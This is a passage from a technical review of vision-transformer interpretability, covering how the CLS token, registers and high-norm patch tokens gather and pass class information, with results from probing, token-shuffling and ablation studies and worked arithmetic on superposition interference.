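| No CLS token, average of patches | 80.3 |

In the full design, CaiT (Class-Attention in Image Transformers), the patch tokens first pass through all their blocks without a CLS token and then stay fixed. A CLS token is then added and attends to them in a short second stage, where only the CLS token changes. Twelve ordinary blocks followed by two of these class-attention blocks reached 80.8 per cent accuracy with almost the same amount of computation as the standard model. The first class-attention block brought most of the benefit, and adding a third brought no more.

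The differences are under one percentage point, so they do not show that an early CLS token does much harm. They do show that a network can work without one if it is trained that way. Removing the token before training cannot show what a standard network does with its early CLS token.

### Swapping CLS tokens between images

*Lab Note* tested that question directly by running images through each of the five models in batches of 128 and shuffling the CLS tokens within each batch at one chosen layer. A photograph of a dog might then continue with the CLS token of a teapot but keep its own patch tokens. If the later layers relied on the label information in the CLS token, accuracy should have dropped as soon as that information was wrong.

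It dropped only when the shuffle came in the last layers, although probes could decode much about the label in earlier layers. The author concludes that the networks never use this early label information, and that they mainly produce patch tokens that separate the classes well whichever CLS token attends to them.

The five models produce their answers in different ways, which matters for this test:

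| Model | What the classifier reads in this experiment |
|---|---|
| Supervised ViT | CLS token |
| BEiT | CLS token, depending on settings |
| DeiT (distilled) | average of the outputs from the CLS token and a second extra token |
| DINOv2 | CLS token joined with the average of the patch tokens |
| CLIP | average of the patch tokens |

For DeiT and DINOv2, the author also ran versions that read only the CLS token. Across these models, shuffling in the last layer reduced accuracy to chance in at least one version, which confirms that the intervention works. CLIP's accuracy, by contrast, hardly changed wherever the shuffle took place, but the classifier in that run did not read the CLS token. Because CLIP's own image embedding does come from the final CLS token, as Chatzoudis and colleagues note, the run does not show how CLIP normally uses that token. Gandelsman and colleagues provide better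 evidence on this. They found that the direct contributions of attention in CLIP's early blocks hardly matter to the final vector.

In a follow-up, the same researcher tested how quickly the lost information returns, using the supervised ViT and a set of small images in 200 classes. The experiment shuffled the CLS tokens at one layer, then applied probes that had been fitted on normal CLS tokens at all the layers. Probe accuracy fell almost to chance at the shuffled layer. In the late layers, it recovered even when the shuffle had happened just one layer before. In the middle layers, it recovered less, and shuffles several layers earlier still reduced it. The earliest layers also seemed unaffected, but accuracy there was low even without shuffling, so it had less room to fall.

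The middle layers thus behave more as the gradual view predicts, because some of the label information in their CLS token depends on what the token held a few layers earlier. Another experiment replaced the CLS token entering each of the last four layers of DINOv2 with one drawn at random from a learned distribution. In the earlier of these layers, the random token picked up more label information from the patches than the network's own CLS token did. In the later ones, the network's own token picked up as much or more.

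These are one researcher's preliminary notes. The researcher had not tuned the training settings for the last experiment, and its results depended on the starting weights. But the central finding about shuffling is simple enough to replicate, and a study with a different task reached the same result.

### Counting squares and rectangles

Huang and Chang (2025), in *Causality ≠ Decodability, and Vice Versa*, fine-tuned a ViT-B/32 to count objects. Each image contained one to ten black shapes, either squares that filled exactly one patch or rectangles that filled three. They used 100 images for each count, three-quarters of them for training, and the model learned to count without error.

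Huang and Chang then used activation patching, which copies an activation from one run of the network into another. In the basic case, one image shows objects A and B and the other shows only A, so the network answers 2 for the first and 1 for the second. If copying a token from the first run into the second changes the answer from 1 to 2, that token carries information the network uses. They also trained linear probes to read the count from single tokens at each layer.

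| Token | Where a probe reads the total count | Where copying it changes the answer |
|---|---|---|
| Object A, present in both images | weakly in the middle layers, above 90% in the final layers | middle layers |
| CLS token | above 90% from the middle layers on | final layers only |

For both kinds of token, the two methods place the important content at different layers. The CLS token holds the count several layers before the network depends on it. The token for object A influences the answer at a depth where a probe can hardly read the total from it, and it no longer influences the answer by the depth where the probe can read the total well.

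The result for object A is surprising because A looks the same in both images, so its token must have picked up something about B by the middle layers. Further examples suggest that such a token holds only part of the count. In one pair, the full image had a rectangle and two squares, and the reduced image had only the rectangle. Copying the rectangle's token raised the answer from 1 to 2 in layers 7 and 8, but never to 3. In another pair, the reduced image lacked only the rectangle, and copying the tokens of both squares raised the answer from 2 to the correct 3. If the count is spread over several tokens, a probe applied to one token at a time will underestimate what they hold together.

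Huang and Chang tentatively suggest that in the middle layers, attention is still moving information from the object tokens into the CLS token, which corrects a wrong CLS token. They think this transfer has finished by the final layers, so the answer depends on the CLS token alone, even though the object tokens may still hold the count.

The same pattern appeared in all 20 image pairs tested, each with two different counts. The setting is still very artificial. Every shape lines up with the patch grid, there are only ten possible answers, and all the results come from a single trained network. The results are persuasive because they agree with the shuffling experiments, which used photographs, a thousand classes and other models.

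### What "used" means

A successful probe does not show that the network uses the direction the probe found. *Causality is Key for Interpretability Claims to Generalise* (2026) points out that many probes can reach the same accuracy with different directions.

*Emergent Vision-Shaped Thinking in Text-Only Reasoning through Multimodal Training* (2026) gives an extreme case from Qwen3-VL-8B, a model that handles both images and text. The task was to distinguish two types of reasoning problem using the model's internal state at one layer. Randomly chosen directions did this with 82.5 per cent accuracy on average, while the direction with by far the strongest effect on the model's behaviour reached only 54 per cent, close to chance. A direction can therefore be easy to read without affecting behaviour, and the reverse is also possible.

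The CLS token attends to the patches, so it picks up information about them even without being trained directly to do so. One example is MAE, a model that learns by filling in missing parts of images and whose training objective doesn't apply to the CLS token. In *Teaching Matters*, Walmer, Suri and colleagues (2023) classified ImageNet photographs by comparing their MAE CLS tokens with those of labelled images. They got 45.2 per cent right, where chance would give 0.1 per cent.

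The shuffling experiments can also miss effects, because accuracy changes only when the model's answer does. Suppose a CLS token collects 10 units of evidence for the right class over twelve blocks, with 2 in place after block 6 and 7 after block 10, and we replace the CLS token of a dog photograph with that of a cat photograph.

| Swap after block | Evidence for cat (from the swapped token) | Evidence for dog (added later) | Answer |
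|---|---|---|---|
| 6 | 2 | 8 | dog |
| 10 | 7 | 3 | cat |

In this example the CLS token fills up gradually, and all of its content counts towards the final score. The early swap reduces the lead of "dog" from 10 units to 6, but accuracy stays the same, so someone who looked only at accuracy would wrongly conclude that the network does not use the first six blocks. Shuffling shows only that the network can get the answer right without the early content, not that it never uses it. Measuring the lead of the correct class after each swap would show whether the network uses that content. Huang and Chang measure the difference between the scores of the two competing answers, and they also found that only CLS token swaps in the final layers changed the prediction.

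### How the CLS token can refill

The two views are compatible if the label information in the CLS token at intermediate blocks is a copy of information that the patch tokens still hold. A probe can decode this copy, so probe accuracy rises with depth. Destroying the copy does little harm because attention in later blocks reads the patch tokens again. After the last attention layer, the CLS token can no longer read the patch tokens, so the answer depends only on what it already holds.

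This works only if the wrong CLS token does not corrupt the original patch tokens, which attend to it. In Vilas and colleagues' model, the class could be identified from the patch tokens equally well when they could not attend to the CLS token, so they do not seem to depend on it. In CaiT, patch tokens never attend to the CLS token, and performance does not suffer.

The wrong content also stays in the residual stream's sum until a later layer cancels it. Later writes may outweigh it, as in the example of the dog and the cat, since the vectors grow with depth and an early contribution becomes a smaller part of the total. Alternatively, later layers may cancel it.

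*From Edges to Depth* (2026) suggests that inserted content can fade quickly. The paper studies how a vision transformer trained only to classify represents distance from the camera. When the experimenters transplanted the distance signal into early layers, less than 5 per cent of the effect remained two layers later. When they transplanted it into the middle of the network, 76 per cent remained after one layer. This is only indirect evidence about the CLS token, because it concerns distance rather than class labels, but it shows that how long an edit lasts can depend heavily on the layer where it is made.

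Jacobs, Fel and colleagues (2025), in *Block-Recurrent Dynamics in ViTs*, tested how tokens in DINOv2, a model trained without labels, recover from a small disturbance. They disturbed a token at one layer and followed its direction through the remaining layers, ignoring its length because vectors get longer with depth. On average, the disturbed token turned back towards its original path. For the CLS token, a disturbance in the late layers changed the final direction more than an early one did. The CLS token also made its sharpest turns near the end of the network, while the patch tokens changed direction more evenly.

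These disturbances were small, whereas a swap replaces the whole token, so the self-correction Jacobs and colleagues saw may not be the same process as refilling. Still, both results suggest that errors in the CLS token become permanent in the late layers.

Early CLS content might still matter in a way that label probes don't capture, because it shapes the CLS token's query and so how much attention each patch gets. A CLS token that encodes a large object on the left could later attend to the relevant patches, even if it doesn't yet encode the object's label. In the DINOv2 random-token experiment, a suitable random token gathered information from the patches better than the real one in the lower of the tested layers, which limits how much this effect can matter there. In the top layers, the real token's history may be an advantage. Also, when the token is swapped at only one layer, the other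 layers can still rebuild what was lost. Replacing it at every layer, as researchers have done in DINO models, is a stricter test.

### Supervised, CLIP and DINO models

How early the CLS token becomes informative depends on training. Walmer and colleagues compared ViT-B/16 models trained in six different ways. At each layer, they grouped the CLS tokens of 5,000 photographs from 50 classes into 50 clusters, without using the labels, and measured how well the clusters matched the classes. They also classified ImageNet photographs by their nearest neighbours, as with MAE.

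In DINO and MoCo, which learn by recognising different versions of the same photograph, class information appeared in the CLS token comparatively early. In the supervised model and CLIP, nearest-neighbour accuracy rose sharply in the last few layers. Despite this late rise, the supervised model reached 83.8 per cent in the final layer, and CLIP reached 75.8 per cent, about the same as DINO's 76.1.

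The supervised model fits the late-readout view in another way. Its patch tokens, averaged over the image, formed good clusters at an earlier layer than its CLS token did. Walmer and colleagues suggest that the patches gather more of the class information in the early layers. In the other five models, the patches did not form good clusters earlier than the CLS token. Ghiasi and colleagues found the strongest evidence for late readout in a supervised ViT-B/16, which may be the type of model that fits this view best.

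In DINO-type models, the CLS token can carry class information early and still change direction sharply in the last layers. Nearest neighbours and clusters depend on where the images' CLS tokens lie relative to each other. If the last layers rotated all CLS tokens in the same way, every token would change direction, but the neighbours and clusters would stay the same. DINO and DINOv2 are also trained differently, so the results of Walmer and colleagues and those of Jacobs and colleagues need not match layer by layer.

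The depth at which a class becomes readable in the CLS token depends at least partly on the training data, even when the architecture stays the same. Gao, Agarwal and colleagues (2026), in *A Mechanistic Analysis of Adversarial Fine-tuning of Vision Transformers*, fine-tuned a supervised ViT-B/16 on blurred or noisy photographs and applied its final classifier to the CLS token at every layer. On images with the kind of damage it had trained on, the correct class ranked first at an earlier layer than in the original model, and the shift was larger for blur than for noise. They counted only images for which the correct class ranked first at some layer.

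## How registers and high-norm patches carry global content to the CLS token

In small vision transformers, the CLS token roughly collects evidence from patch tokens that each describe one part of the image. In larger models, a few patch tokens hold information about the whole image rather than their own part. Many newer models add learned tokens, called registers, that take over this role. Much of the CLS token's attention goes to registers, but in several experiments, replacing their content with a constant barely reduced accuracy.

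### Background patches that describe the whole image

In *Vision Transformers Need Registers*, Darcet, Oquab and colleagues (2023) traced bright spots in DINOv2's attention maps, mostly over plain background, to patch tokens whose output vectors were unusually long. In the giant DINOv2 model, which has 40 blocks and 1.1 billion parameters, most patch tokens had an output norm below 100, but 2.37 per cent had one above 150. These high-norm patches became distinct around block 15 and appeared only after the first third of training. Of six sizes of DINOv2, only the three largest had them, but OpenCLIP (an open reproduction of CLIP) and the supervised DeiT-III had them even in their base-sized versions.

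High-norm patches tend to occur where a patch looks almost the same as its neighbours, so overwriting it loses little information. Darcet and colleagues trained linear probes on single tokens from the giant model to find out what such patches hold. The table gives the probes' accuracy in per cent.

| What the probe predicts | Ordinary patch | High-norm patch | CLS token |
|---|---|---|---|
| Position of the patch | 41.7 | 22.8 | not tested |
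| Type of aircraft | 17.1 | 79.1 | 87.3 |
| Type of car | 10.8 | 85.2 | 91.5 |
| ImageNet class | 65.8 | 69.0 | 86.0 |

High-norm patches usually lie in the background, yet they contain far more information than ordinary patches about which aircraft or car is in the picture, and less about their own location. Darcet and colleagues concluded that large models reuse redundant patches to store and process global information.

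They then retrained several models with registers, extra tokens that the model adds to the input sequence and discards at the end. The high-norm patches disappeared, and high-norm vectors appeared among the registers instead. In a DINOv2 model with one register, a probe on that register identified 71.1 per cent of aircraft, close to the 73.3 per cent for high-norm patches in the matching model without registers. The cleaner patch tokens also helped with tasks that depend on location. The success rate of one method that finds objects without labels rose from 35.3 to 55.4 per cent on a standard set of photographs.

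### The neurons that produce the long vectors

*Vision Transformers Don't Need Trained Registers* (Jiang, Dravid and colleagues, 2025) traced the high norms to a few neurons. In a base-sized OpenCLIP model, the norms of some patches jump after the layer 6 MLP, and the CLS token's attention concentrates on those patches soon afterwards. Fewer than ten neurons in that MLP were consistently very active on high-norm patches.

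To test whether such neurons cause the high norms, Jiang and colleagues averaged each neuron's activation over the high-norm positions in many images and selected the ten most active neurons from the layers before the jump. While the model processed an image, they copied each selected neuron's highest activation to a chosen position and set the neuron to zero everywhere else. The high-norm vector and the CLS token's attention moved to the chosen position. Giving the same large activations to randomly chosen neurons did not have this effect, so the direction a neuron writes in matters as well as the size of its activation.

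The chosen position can also be an extra token outside the image. Jiang and colleagues added a token that started as all zeros and was absent during training, and sent the neurons' output there. In DINOv2 ViT-L/14, a probe on this token identified the ImageNet class in 84.5 per cent of cases, the same as a probe on a high-norm patch. The figure was 83.1 per cent for a trained register and 73.3 per cent for a patch at the centre of the image. An untrained token can gather global content because attention updates it in every block, like all the other tokens.

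When a patch becomes a high-norm token, the network apparently can no longer use the patch's local content. An attacker can often make CLIP misclassify an object by writing a different word on it. When Jiang and colleagues used the same technique to move the high-norm vectors onto the patches with the writing, the attack's success rate fell from 50.5 to 7.5 per cent.

### The last CLS update in large models

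Lappe and Giese (2025), in *Register and [CLS] tokens yield a decoupling of local and global features*, examined how much of the CLS token's final update comes from registers in four sizes of DINOv2 with registers. Attention output is a sum over source tokens, so they split the last layer's output into a patch part and a register part, leaving out the CLS token's attention to itself. In the small and base models, most of the attention went to patches. In the large and giant models, more of it went to registers, although the giant model varied widely between images, and in some of them almost none went to patches.

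Since attention weights alone can mislead, Lappe and Giese also removed each part in turn and compared the remaining output with the full one. They used centred kernel alignment (CKA). If $X$ and $Y$ are tables with one row per image, from which the average row has been subtracted, then

$$\mathrm{CKA}(X,Y)=\frac{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}YY^{\top})}{\sqrt{\mathrm{tr}(XX^{\top}XX^{\top})\,\mathrm{tr}(YY^{\top}YY^{\top})}}$$

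The matrix $XX^{\top}$ contains the dot products between all pairs of images, so CKA is high when both tables arrange the images in the same way relative to each other.

In the small and base models, the patch part alone matched the full output almost perfectly. The match was much worse in larger models. In the giant model, the register part represented the full output better than the patch part did, and for one image the patch part was nearly at right angles to the full output, with a cosine similarity of −0.009. A classifier trained on the full output also performed poorly on the patch part in the two larger models. Lappe and Giese call this a decoupling of local and global features. A clean attention map from such a model shows which patches feed the patch part, but that part may contribute little to the full output.

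They also examined whether registers contain image-specific information. In the giant model, the register with the highest norm has an average cosine similarity of 0.9989 between images, but a few huge coordinates dominate this figure, so it doesn't rule out differences in the others. Suppose one coordinate is always 100 and the rest of the vector has length 3.3 and points in an unrelated direction for each image. The cosine similarity between two images is then 10,000/(10,000 + 3.3²), or about 0.9989, even though every other coordinate is different. LayerNorm scales the huge coordinates down before attention computes keys and values, so the smaller ones can still affect the result.

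Lappe and Giese argue that removing registers would not restore the link between patches and the CLS token, because the residual connection carries the CLS token's earlier content past the attention layer. They compared the length of this carried-over vector with that of the patch contribution in DINOv2 models without registers. The carried-over vector was much longer in the giant model, where the CLS token was already close to its final direction before the last block. In the three smaller models, the CLS token changed direction sharply in that block. A long vector could consist mostly of content shared by all images. The CKA comparison removes shared content, and it also showed a poor match between the patch contribution and the full output in the larger models.

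The last attention layer of the giant model therefore seems to make only small corrections to an answer already present in the CLS token. Lappe and Giese suggest that very large models have enough capacity to finish most of the computation early. To make attention maps easier to interpret, they recommend building models without registers and without a CLS token in the hidden layers, much as CaiT adds its CLS token only at the end. They leave open how much this would reduce accuracy.

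### Replacing registers with plausible substitutes

If registers supply so much of the CLS update, destroying their content should harm classification. Parodi, Matelsky and Segado (2026), in *Zero-Ablation Overstates Register Content Dependence in DINO Vision Transformers*, found that the result depends almost entirely on what takes its place. They tested small and base versions of DINOv2 with registers and of DINOv3, a later model that also has four. After every block, they overwrote all the registers in one of four ways:

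- with zeros;
- with the average value for that layer, calculated over 5,000 images;
- with random noise that had the same mean and variance as real registers;
- with the registers of other images in the same batch, shuffled separately at each layer.

They then trained linear classifiers on the CLS token for ImageNet classes and on the patch tokens for segmentation. These are the results for the small models, in per cent:

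| Registers | DINOv2: classification | DINOv2: segmentation | DINOv3: classification | DINOv3: segmentation |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Unaltered | 67.3 | 71.3 | 62.0 | 78.5 |
| Zeros | 48.4 | 61.7 | 25.4 | 47.6 |
| Average | 67.0 | 71.6 | 62.1 | 78.6 |
| Noise | 67.0 | 71.5 | 62.0 | 78.6 |
| Shuffled | 67.8 | 71.2 | 62.0 | 78.6 |

Zeroing the registers lowered DINOv3's classification score by 36.6 points, but none of the other replacements changed any result by more than about a point. The pattern was the same for matching patches between two views of an image, and for the base-sized models. Probes could predict the class from individual registers, but these tasks evidently did not depend on that information.

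Zeroing registers is so damaging because they remain in the sequence. LayerNorm turns a vector of zeros into its learned offset $\beta$, so all four registers get the same key and the same value in each head, unlike anything in the network's training. The disturbance then spreads from block to block. At the last layer of DINOv3, zeroing changed the attention pattern 177 times as much as averaging did, as measured by Jensen–Shannon divergence, which quantifies the difference between two probability distributions. Zeroing four random patches in a small model lowered performance by at most one point, so registers are also more sensitive than other tokens.

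Parodi and colleagues checked that their substitutes altered the network's internal state. In DINOv2, the patch tokens kept a cosine similarity of about 0.95 to 0.96 with their original values. In DINOv3 it was 0.998 or higher, so the substitutes barely changed them. This result still supports the view that the patches hardly depend on the image-specific content of registers, but it makes the stable accuracy in DINOv3 less surprising.

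Two experiments extend the result to other models. Sun, Chen and colleagues (2024), in *Massive Activations in Large Language Models*, had already fixed all the registers of DINOv2 at their averages in every layer. ImageNet accuracy went from 81.9 to 81.7 per cent in the small model and stayed at 87.0 per cent in the giant one. Jiang and colleagues switched off the neurons that produce high-norm patches in OpenCLIP, and accuracy fell from 71.3 to 55.6 per cent. They then gave each attention head one extra key and value, both the same for every image, and accuracy returned to 71.3 per cent. Sun and colleagues describe registers as biases, meaning constants that attention needs to work properly.

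In *Decoding the Functional Roles of Register and High-Norm Patch Tokens*, Varma, Rufail and colleagues (2026) replaced registers in the small DINOv2 model with their averages, one at a time. The first replacement made almost no difference, but the second reduced the cosine similarity of the model's representations by about half. This is hard to reconcile with the results of Parodi and colleagues, who replaced all four registers with averages in a model of the same type and found a similarity of 0.959. The discrepancy might come from how the averages were calculated. For example, if the average combined several registers, it would not resemble any of them.

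Varma and colleagues also used sparse autoencoders, which rebuild a token from a few active features. Removing the five most active register features reduced similarity by 48 per cent, and removing the five least active reduced it by 47 per cent. Because these losses are so similar, most of the damage seems to come from replacing a register with an imperfect reconstruction, regardless of which features are missing. The study's comparison with high-norm patches is also weak, because it uses the 2.37 per cent of patch tokens with the largest norms in the small DINOv2 model, where Darcet and colleagues found no high-norm patches.

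### How a constant register can still shape the CLS token

Fixed registers leave the giant model's accuracy unchanged, yet its register part matches the full attention output better than the patch part does. The match can't come from a contribution that is the same for every image, since CKA subtracts the average. But the contribution can vary even when the registers are constant. If $\mathbf{u}_j^h$ is the fixed vector that head $h$ reads from register $j$, and $a_j^h$ is the attention weight it gives that register, the register part of the update is

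$$\sum_{h}\sum_{j=1}^{4} a_j^h\,\mathbf{u}_j^h$$

The weights $a_j^h$ still depend on the image, through the CLS token's query and the patches that compete for attention. If a register has a weight of 0.2 for one image and 0.8 for another, it adds four times as much in the same direction for the second image. With 24 heads and four registers, the giant model can combine 96 fixed vectors in different proportions. The information that distinguishes the images would then come from the CLS token and the patches, and the registers would supply only the fixed vectors.

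Alternatively, the registers may carry image-specific content that the CLS token can also get elsewhere. *Leveraging Registers in Vision Transformers for Robust Adaptation* (Yellapragada, Thopalli and colleagues, 2025) reports that registers contain useful information that the CLS token doesn't capture. A new classifier can benefit from reading the registers directly, even if the original network does well without that information. Because Lappe and Giese left the residual connection out of their comparison between registers and patches, the low accuracy of the patch part doesn't mean that the complete CLS token would fail without the registers' content.

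Repeating the CKA comparison with registers fixed at their averages would help separate these explanations. If the register part still matched the full output, the variation would have to come from the attention weights.

In either case, the patches remain the original source of image content. When every register is constant after every block, registers cannot pass image information from one block to the next, so any image information in the CLS token must have come from patch tokens at some depth. The small and base models in Parodi and colleagues' experiments showed no loss in performance under this condition. The giant model's result is less conclusive for the CLS token, because DINOv2 classifiers often also use the average of the patch tokens.

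*A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* (2026) reports similar tests on attention sinks in pretrained vision transformers. Some sinks add almost nothing to other tokens, and replacing their value vectors with zeros, averages or another image's values hardly changed the final patch tokens. Other sinks add a substantial shared vector to many tokens, but the replacement tests suggest that this vector may not need to be specific to the image.

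### Whether the CLS token sends content back to the patches

Tong, Jin and colleagues (2025), in *FlowCut*, argue that the CLS token also works as a relay, collecting content from all over the image and passing it back to the patches. They studied the image encoders of vision-language models to decide which patches the language model could do without. For every token in every layer, they identified the token it attended to most. In the early layers, patches attended mainly to their neighbours and the CLS token, while the CLS token attended broadly. In deeper layers, the patches and the CLS token attended most to the same few patches, which were often far away. Tong and colleagues inferred that the patches must have received information about distant regions through the CLS token.

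The attention maps don't establish this. The CLS token can be a patch's largest single source even if it receives only 10 per cent of the patch's attention and the other 90 per cent is spread thinly over hundreds of patches. Content can also travel from neighbour to neighbour over several blocks. *A Unifying View of Attention Sinks* describes the same shift with depth, from the CLS token to a few patches, as a change in which tokens act as sinks, so the early attention to the CLS token may transfer little content. With FlowCut, one model kept 96 per cent of its performance with only 64 of 576 image tokens left, but this only shows that the method selects useful patches.

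An intervention on the CLS token is a better test of the relay. When Vilas and colleagues stopped patches from attending to the CLS token in a supervised ViT-B/32, the patches identified the correct class as often as before, so that model did not need a relay for class information. Parodi and colleagues found what looks like the opposite in DINOv2. They set the CLS token to zero after every block and measured segmentation, which uses only the patch tokens. The scores are in per cent:

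| Small model | CLS token unaltered | CLS token zeroed |
|---|---|---|
| DINOv2 without registers | 70.8 | 33.7 |
| DINOv2 with registers | 71.3 | 70.7 |
| DINOv3 | 78.5 | 78.5 |

Zeroing the CLS token lowered the score by 37.1 points without registers, but by only about 0.7 points in DINOv2 with registers. Parodi and colleagues conclude that registers keep the patches from depending on the CLS token.

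But this comparison relies on zeroing, the method that made registers look indispensable. In a small model without registers or high-norm patches, the CLS token may be the only token that can supply the constant that attention needs. Zeroing it would then harm the patches even if they used none of its image content. In a model with registers, the registers could supply the constant instead, so zeroing the CLS token would do little. The table would therefore look the same whether the patches used the CLS token's image content or only the constant.

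Replacing the CLS token with its average would help to decide between these explanations, but Parodi and colleagues report that control only for classification, in both the main text and the supplement. Accuracy fell to 0.1 per cent, which they take as evidence that the CLS token's content, unlike that of registers, is specific to the image, but it would have fallen to 0.1 per cent in any case. Their procedure also overwrites the CLS token after the last block, which is the vector the classifier reads. The classifier therefore receives the same input for every image and can do no better than chance among 1,000 classes.

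A fairer test would leave the last block's output unchanged, so that this block could refill the CLS token. Ghiasi and colleagues ran a similar test on a supervised model, which kept 93 per cent of its accuracy when the CLS token was held constant until the last block. The missing experiment for the patches would give DINOv2 without registers an average or shuffled CLS token in every block and measure segmentation again. If the score stayed near 70.8 per cent, the patches would depend only on having a plausible CLS token. If it fell towards 33.7 per cent, they would depend on image-specific information in the CLS token, as the relay hypothesis predicts.

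## How content passes from block to block, and how much it interferes

Every block adds to the same 768 numbers in the CLS token, so content added early has to remain readable after later blocks add theirs.

### The residual stream as a shared channel

Elhage and colleagues describe the residual stream as a communication channel that does no processing itself. A layer reads from the stream by multiplying its vector by a matrix, and writes to it by adding its output to that vector. Because the stream only adds, a layer in block 9 can read what a layer in block 3 wrote without help from the blocks in between. Multiplying the earlier layer's output matrix by the later layer's input matrix shows how strongly the two are directly connected. If the product is zero, nothing the earlier layer writes reaches the later one directly.

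Layers can avoid disturbing each other by writing to separate sets of directions, or subspaces. Each head in ViT-Base/16 produces 64 numbers, so it writes to a subspace of at most 64 dimensions. The twelve heads of one block could each have their own subspace, but together they would fill all 768 dimensions. The whole network has 144 heads, which could use 9,216 dimensions in total, and 36,864 MLP neurons that also write to the stream. They therefore have to share dimensions unless most of them use far less than their full width.

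Deleting old content would free some room. Elhage and colleagues saw hints of this in language models, where the output weights of some MLP neurons point roughly opposite to their input weights. Such a neuron responds to content along a direction and adds the negative of that content. Elhage and colleagues caution that these neurons may delete content only in certain situations.

*Talking Heads* reports that some layers in language models write features into low-dimensional subspaces, which serve as narrow channels that later layers read from. In GPT-2, one of these subspaces had only three dimensions.

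Basile, Maiorca and colleagues (2025), in *ResiDual Transformer Alignment with Spectral Decomposition*, measured how many dimensions the heads use in vision transformers. They ran 80,000 ImageNet photographs through five large models with 64-dimensional heads and estimated the dimension of each head's output in two ways. The linear estimate is the number of perpendicular directions needed to account for 99 per cent of the variance. The nonlinear estimate is the number of variables needed to describe the data, even if the data lie on a curved surface. For points on a circle, the linear estimate would be 2 and the nonlinear one 1. The table gives averages over the heads of a layer for three of the models.

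| Model | Linear, first layer | Linear, last layer | Nonlinear, first layer | Nonlinear, highest | Nonlinear, last layer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenCLIP | 33.4 | 60.2 | 20.2 | 30.5 | 19.1 |
| DINOv2 | 11.8 | 62.6 | 11.5 | 27.4 | 14.6 |
| Supervised ViT | 15.0 | 61.6 | 13.1 | 34.5 | 24.2 |

By the nonlinear estimate, heads use only a fraction of their width at any depth. Whether they can use separate subspaces depends on the linear estimate, though, because a curved surface of low dimension can still extend in many directions. These models have 16 heads per block and 1,024 coordinates. In DINOv2, the heads take up about 16 × 11.8 = 189 dimensions in the first block and about 1,002 in the last, which is nearly the whole stream. Late blocks therefore can't all have separate subspaces, although many of these dimensions carry little variance.

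Signals that share the output vector can interfere with each other. For some tasks, Basile and colleagues found that the outputs of selected CLIP heads matched the text descriptions better than the complete image vector did. They attribute this to the other heads and the MLP layers, which add signals unrelated to the task. They also reweighted the main directions of the heads' outputs for each task, which brought accuracy close to that of retraining the whole model.

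### How much comes through the skip connection

The residual connection around a layer is also called a skip connection. In an early study of vision transformers, Raghu, Unterthiner and colleagues (2021), in *Do Vision Transformers See Like Convolutional Neural Networks?*, compared the length of the vector that arrives through it with the length of what the layer adds:

$$\frac{\lVert \mathbf{z} \rVert}{\lVert f(\mathbf{z}) \rVert}$$

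Here $\mathbf{z}$ is the incoming vector and $f(\mathbf{z})$ is the output of the attention or MLP layer. In a ViT-B/16 trained on ImageNet, the ratio for the CLS token was high in the first half of the network and low in the second, so the early blocks changed the token relatively little and the later blocks changed it more. Patch tokens showed the opposite pattern. This fits the evidence that supervised models process the image mainly in the patch tokens and move information into the CLS token late. The pattern does not hold for every model, since the CLS token of the giant DINOv2 hardly changes direction in its last block.

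A high ratio at each layer can still add up to a large change. Suppose every layer's write is one-fifth as long as the incoming vector and at right angles to it. After one layer, the token's cosine similarity to its previous state is 0.98. Each write increases the squared length by 4 per cent, so after 24 layers the squared length has grown by a factor of 2.56, and the similarity to the starting vector has fallen to 0.62. The starting vector is still in the sum in full, but it accounts for only 39 per cent of the squared length.

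A vector's length is also a poor measure of the information it carries, because a long vector may be nearly the same for every image. Raghu and colleagues therefore also trained models without the skip connections in one block. Accuracy fell by 4 per cent when the block was in the middle of the network, and the representations before and after that block no longer resembled each other. In the model with all its skip connections, most patch tokens in the final block resembled their own image patch more than any other, so some local content lasts through the whole network.

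More recently, Jacobs and colleagues compared each token with itself at other depths and found that the layers form a few consecutive phases, with tokens more similar within a phase than between phases. They then trained a substitute for DINOv2 that repeatedly applies a small number of blocks. Two blocks recovered 96 per cent of the original's ImageNet accuracy, and three recovered 98 per cent. A block that runs several times in a row has to read and write along the same directions each time, so the format of the content may be fairly stable within a phase. Replacing a layer with one from the same phase preserved accuracy, while using one from a different phase made the model collapse.

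### The arithmetic of interference

When a network stores features in superposition, their directions overlap and readings become inexact. Let $\mathbf{f}_j$ be the unit direction of feature $j$ and $s_j$ its strength in the current image. The vector is the sum of all $s_j\mathbf{f}_j$, and its dot product with $\mathbf{f}_i$ is

$$s_i + \sum_{j\neq i} s_j\,(\mathbf{f}_j\cdot\mathbf{f}_i)$$

The first term is the correct value, and the second is interference. Each dot product in the second term is the cosine of the angle between two feature directions.

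For random directions, the typical size of this cosine depends on the number of dimensions. The squared components of a unit vector along 768 perpendicular axes add up to 1, and no axis is favoured, so each averages 1/768. The root-mean-square cosine is therefore 1/√768, or about 0.036. When 32 other features are active at strength 1, the errors they add to a reading have random signs and partly cancel, leaving a total error with a standard deviation of √(32/768), or about 0.20. A feature of strength 1 therefore typically gives a reading between 0.8 and 1.2.

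The noise depends on how many features are active at once, not on how many the network can represent, so superposition works best when each image activates only a few features. The last column below gives the chance that a feature absent from the image reads above 0.5, assuming normally distributed noise.

| Other active features | Noise in a reading | Absent feature reads above 0.5 |
|---|---|---|
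| 8 | 0.10 | less than 0.0001% |
| 32 | 0.20 | 0.7% |
| 128 | 0.41 | 11% |
| 768 | 1.00 | 31% |

Even a false-reading rate of 0.7 per cent can be a problem if many features are read at once. Among 10,000 absent features, about 70 would pass the threshold, more than twice the number actually present. Raising the threshold to 0.8 would remove nearly all of these false readings, but would also miss about 16 per cent of the features present at strength 1. So with 32 active features, a layer can read one particular feature with little interference, but an attempt to list every feature in the vector would produce many errors.

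### When directions are not random

The feature directions that a network learns can be better or worse than random ones. In *Toy Models of Superposition*, Elhage and colleagues trained very small networks to store five features in two dimensions. When features were often active, the networks represented the two most important ones in a dimension each and dropped the other three. When features were rare, the networks stored all five in directions that formed a regular pentagon.

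The damage from interference also depends on which features occur together. *Finding Neurons in a Haystack* (2023) distinguishes two kinds of interference between two features. In alternating interference, only one feature is present, but the network may respond as if the other were present too. In simultaneous interference, both are present, but the network may respond as if only one were present at double strength. If each feature appears independently in 1 per cent of images, exactly one appears in about 2 per cent and both in only 0.01 per cent. Rare, independent features therefore hardly ever interfere simultaneously, and mutually exclusive features never do. *From Flat to Hierarchical* (2025) makes the similar point that two learned feature directions can be almost parallel without doing harm, as long as no input activates both.

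Features that regularly appear together can cause far more interference than the random estimate predicts. If the same 32 active features each have a cosine of 0.036 to the feature being read, all with the same sign, their errors add up instead of cancelling. The total is 32 × 0.036, or about 1.15, so an absent feature would read as strongly as a present one.

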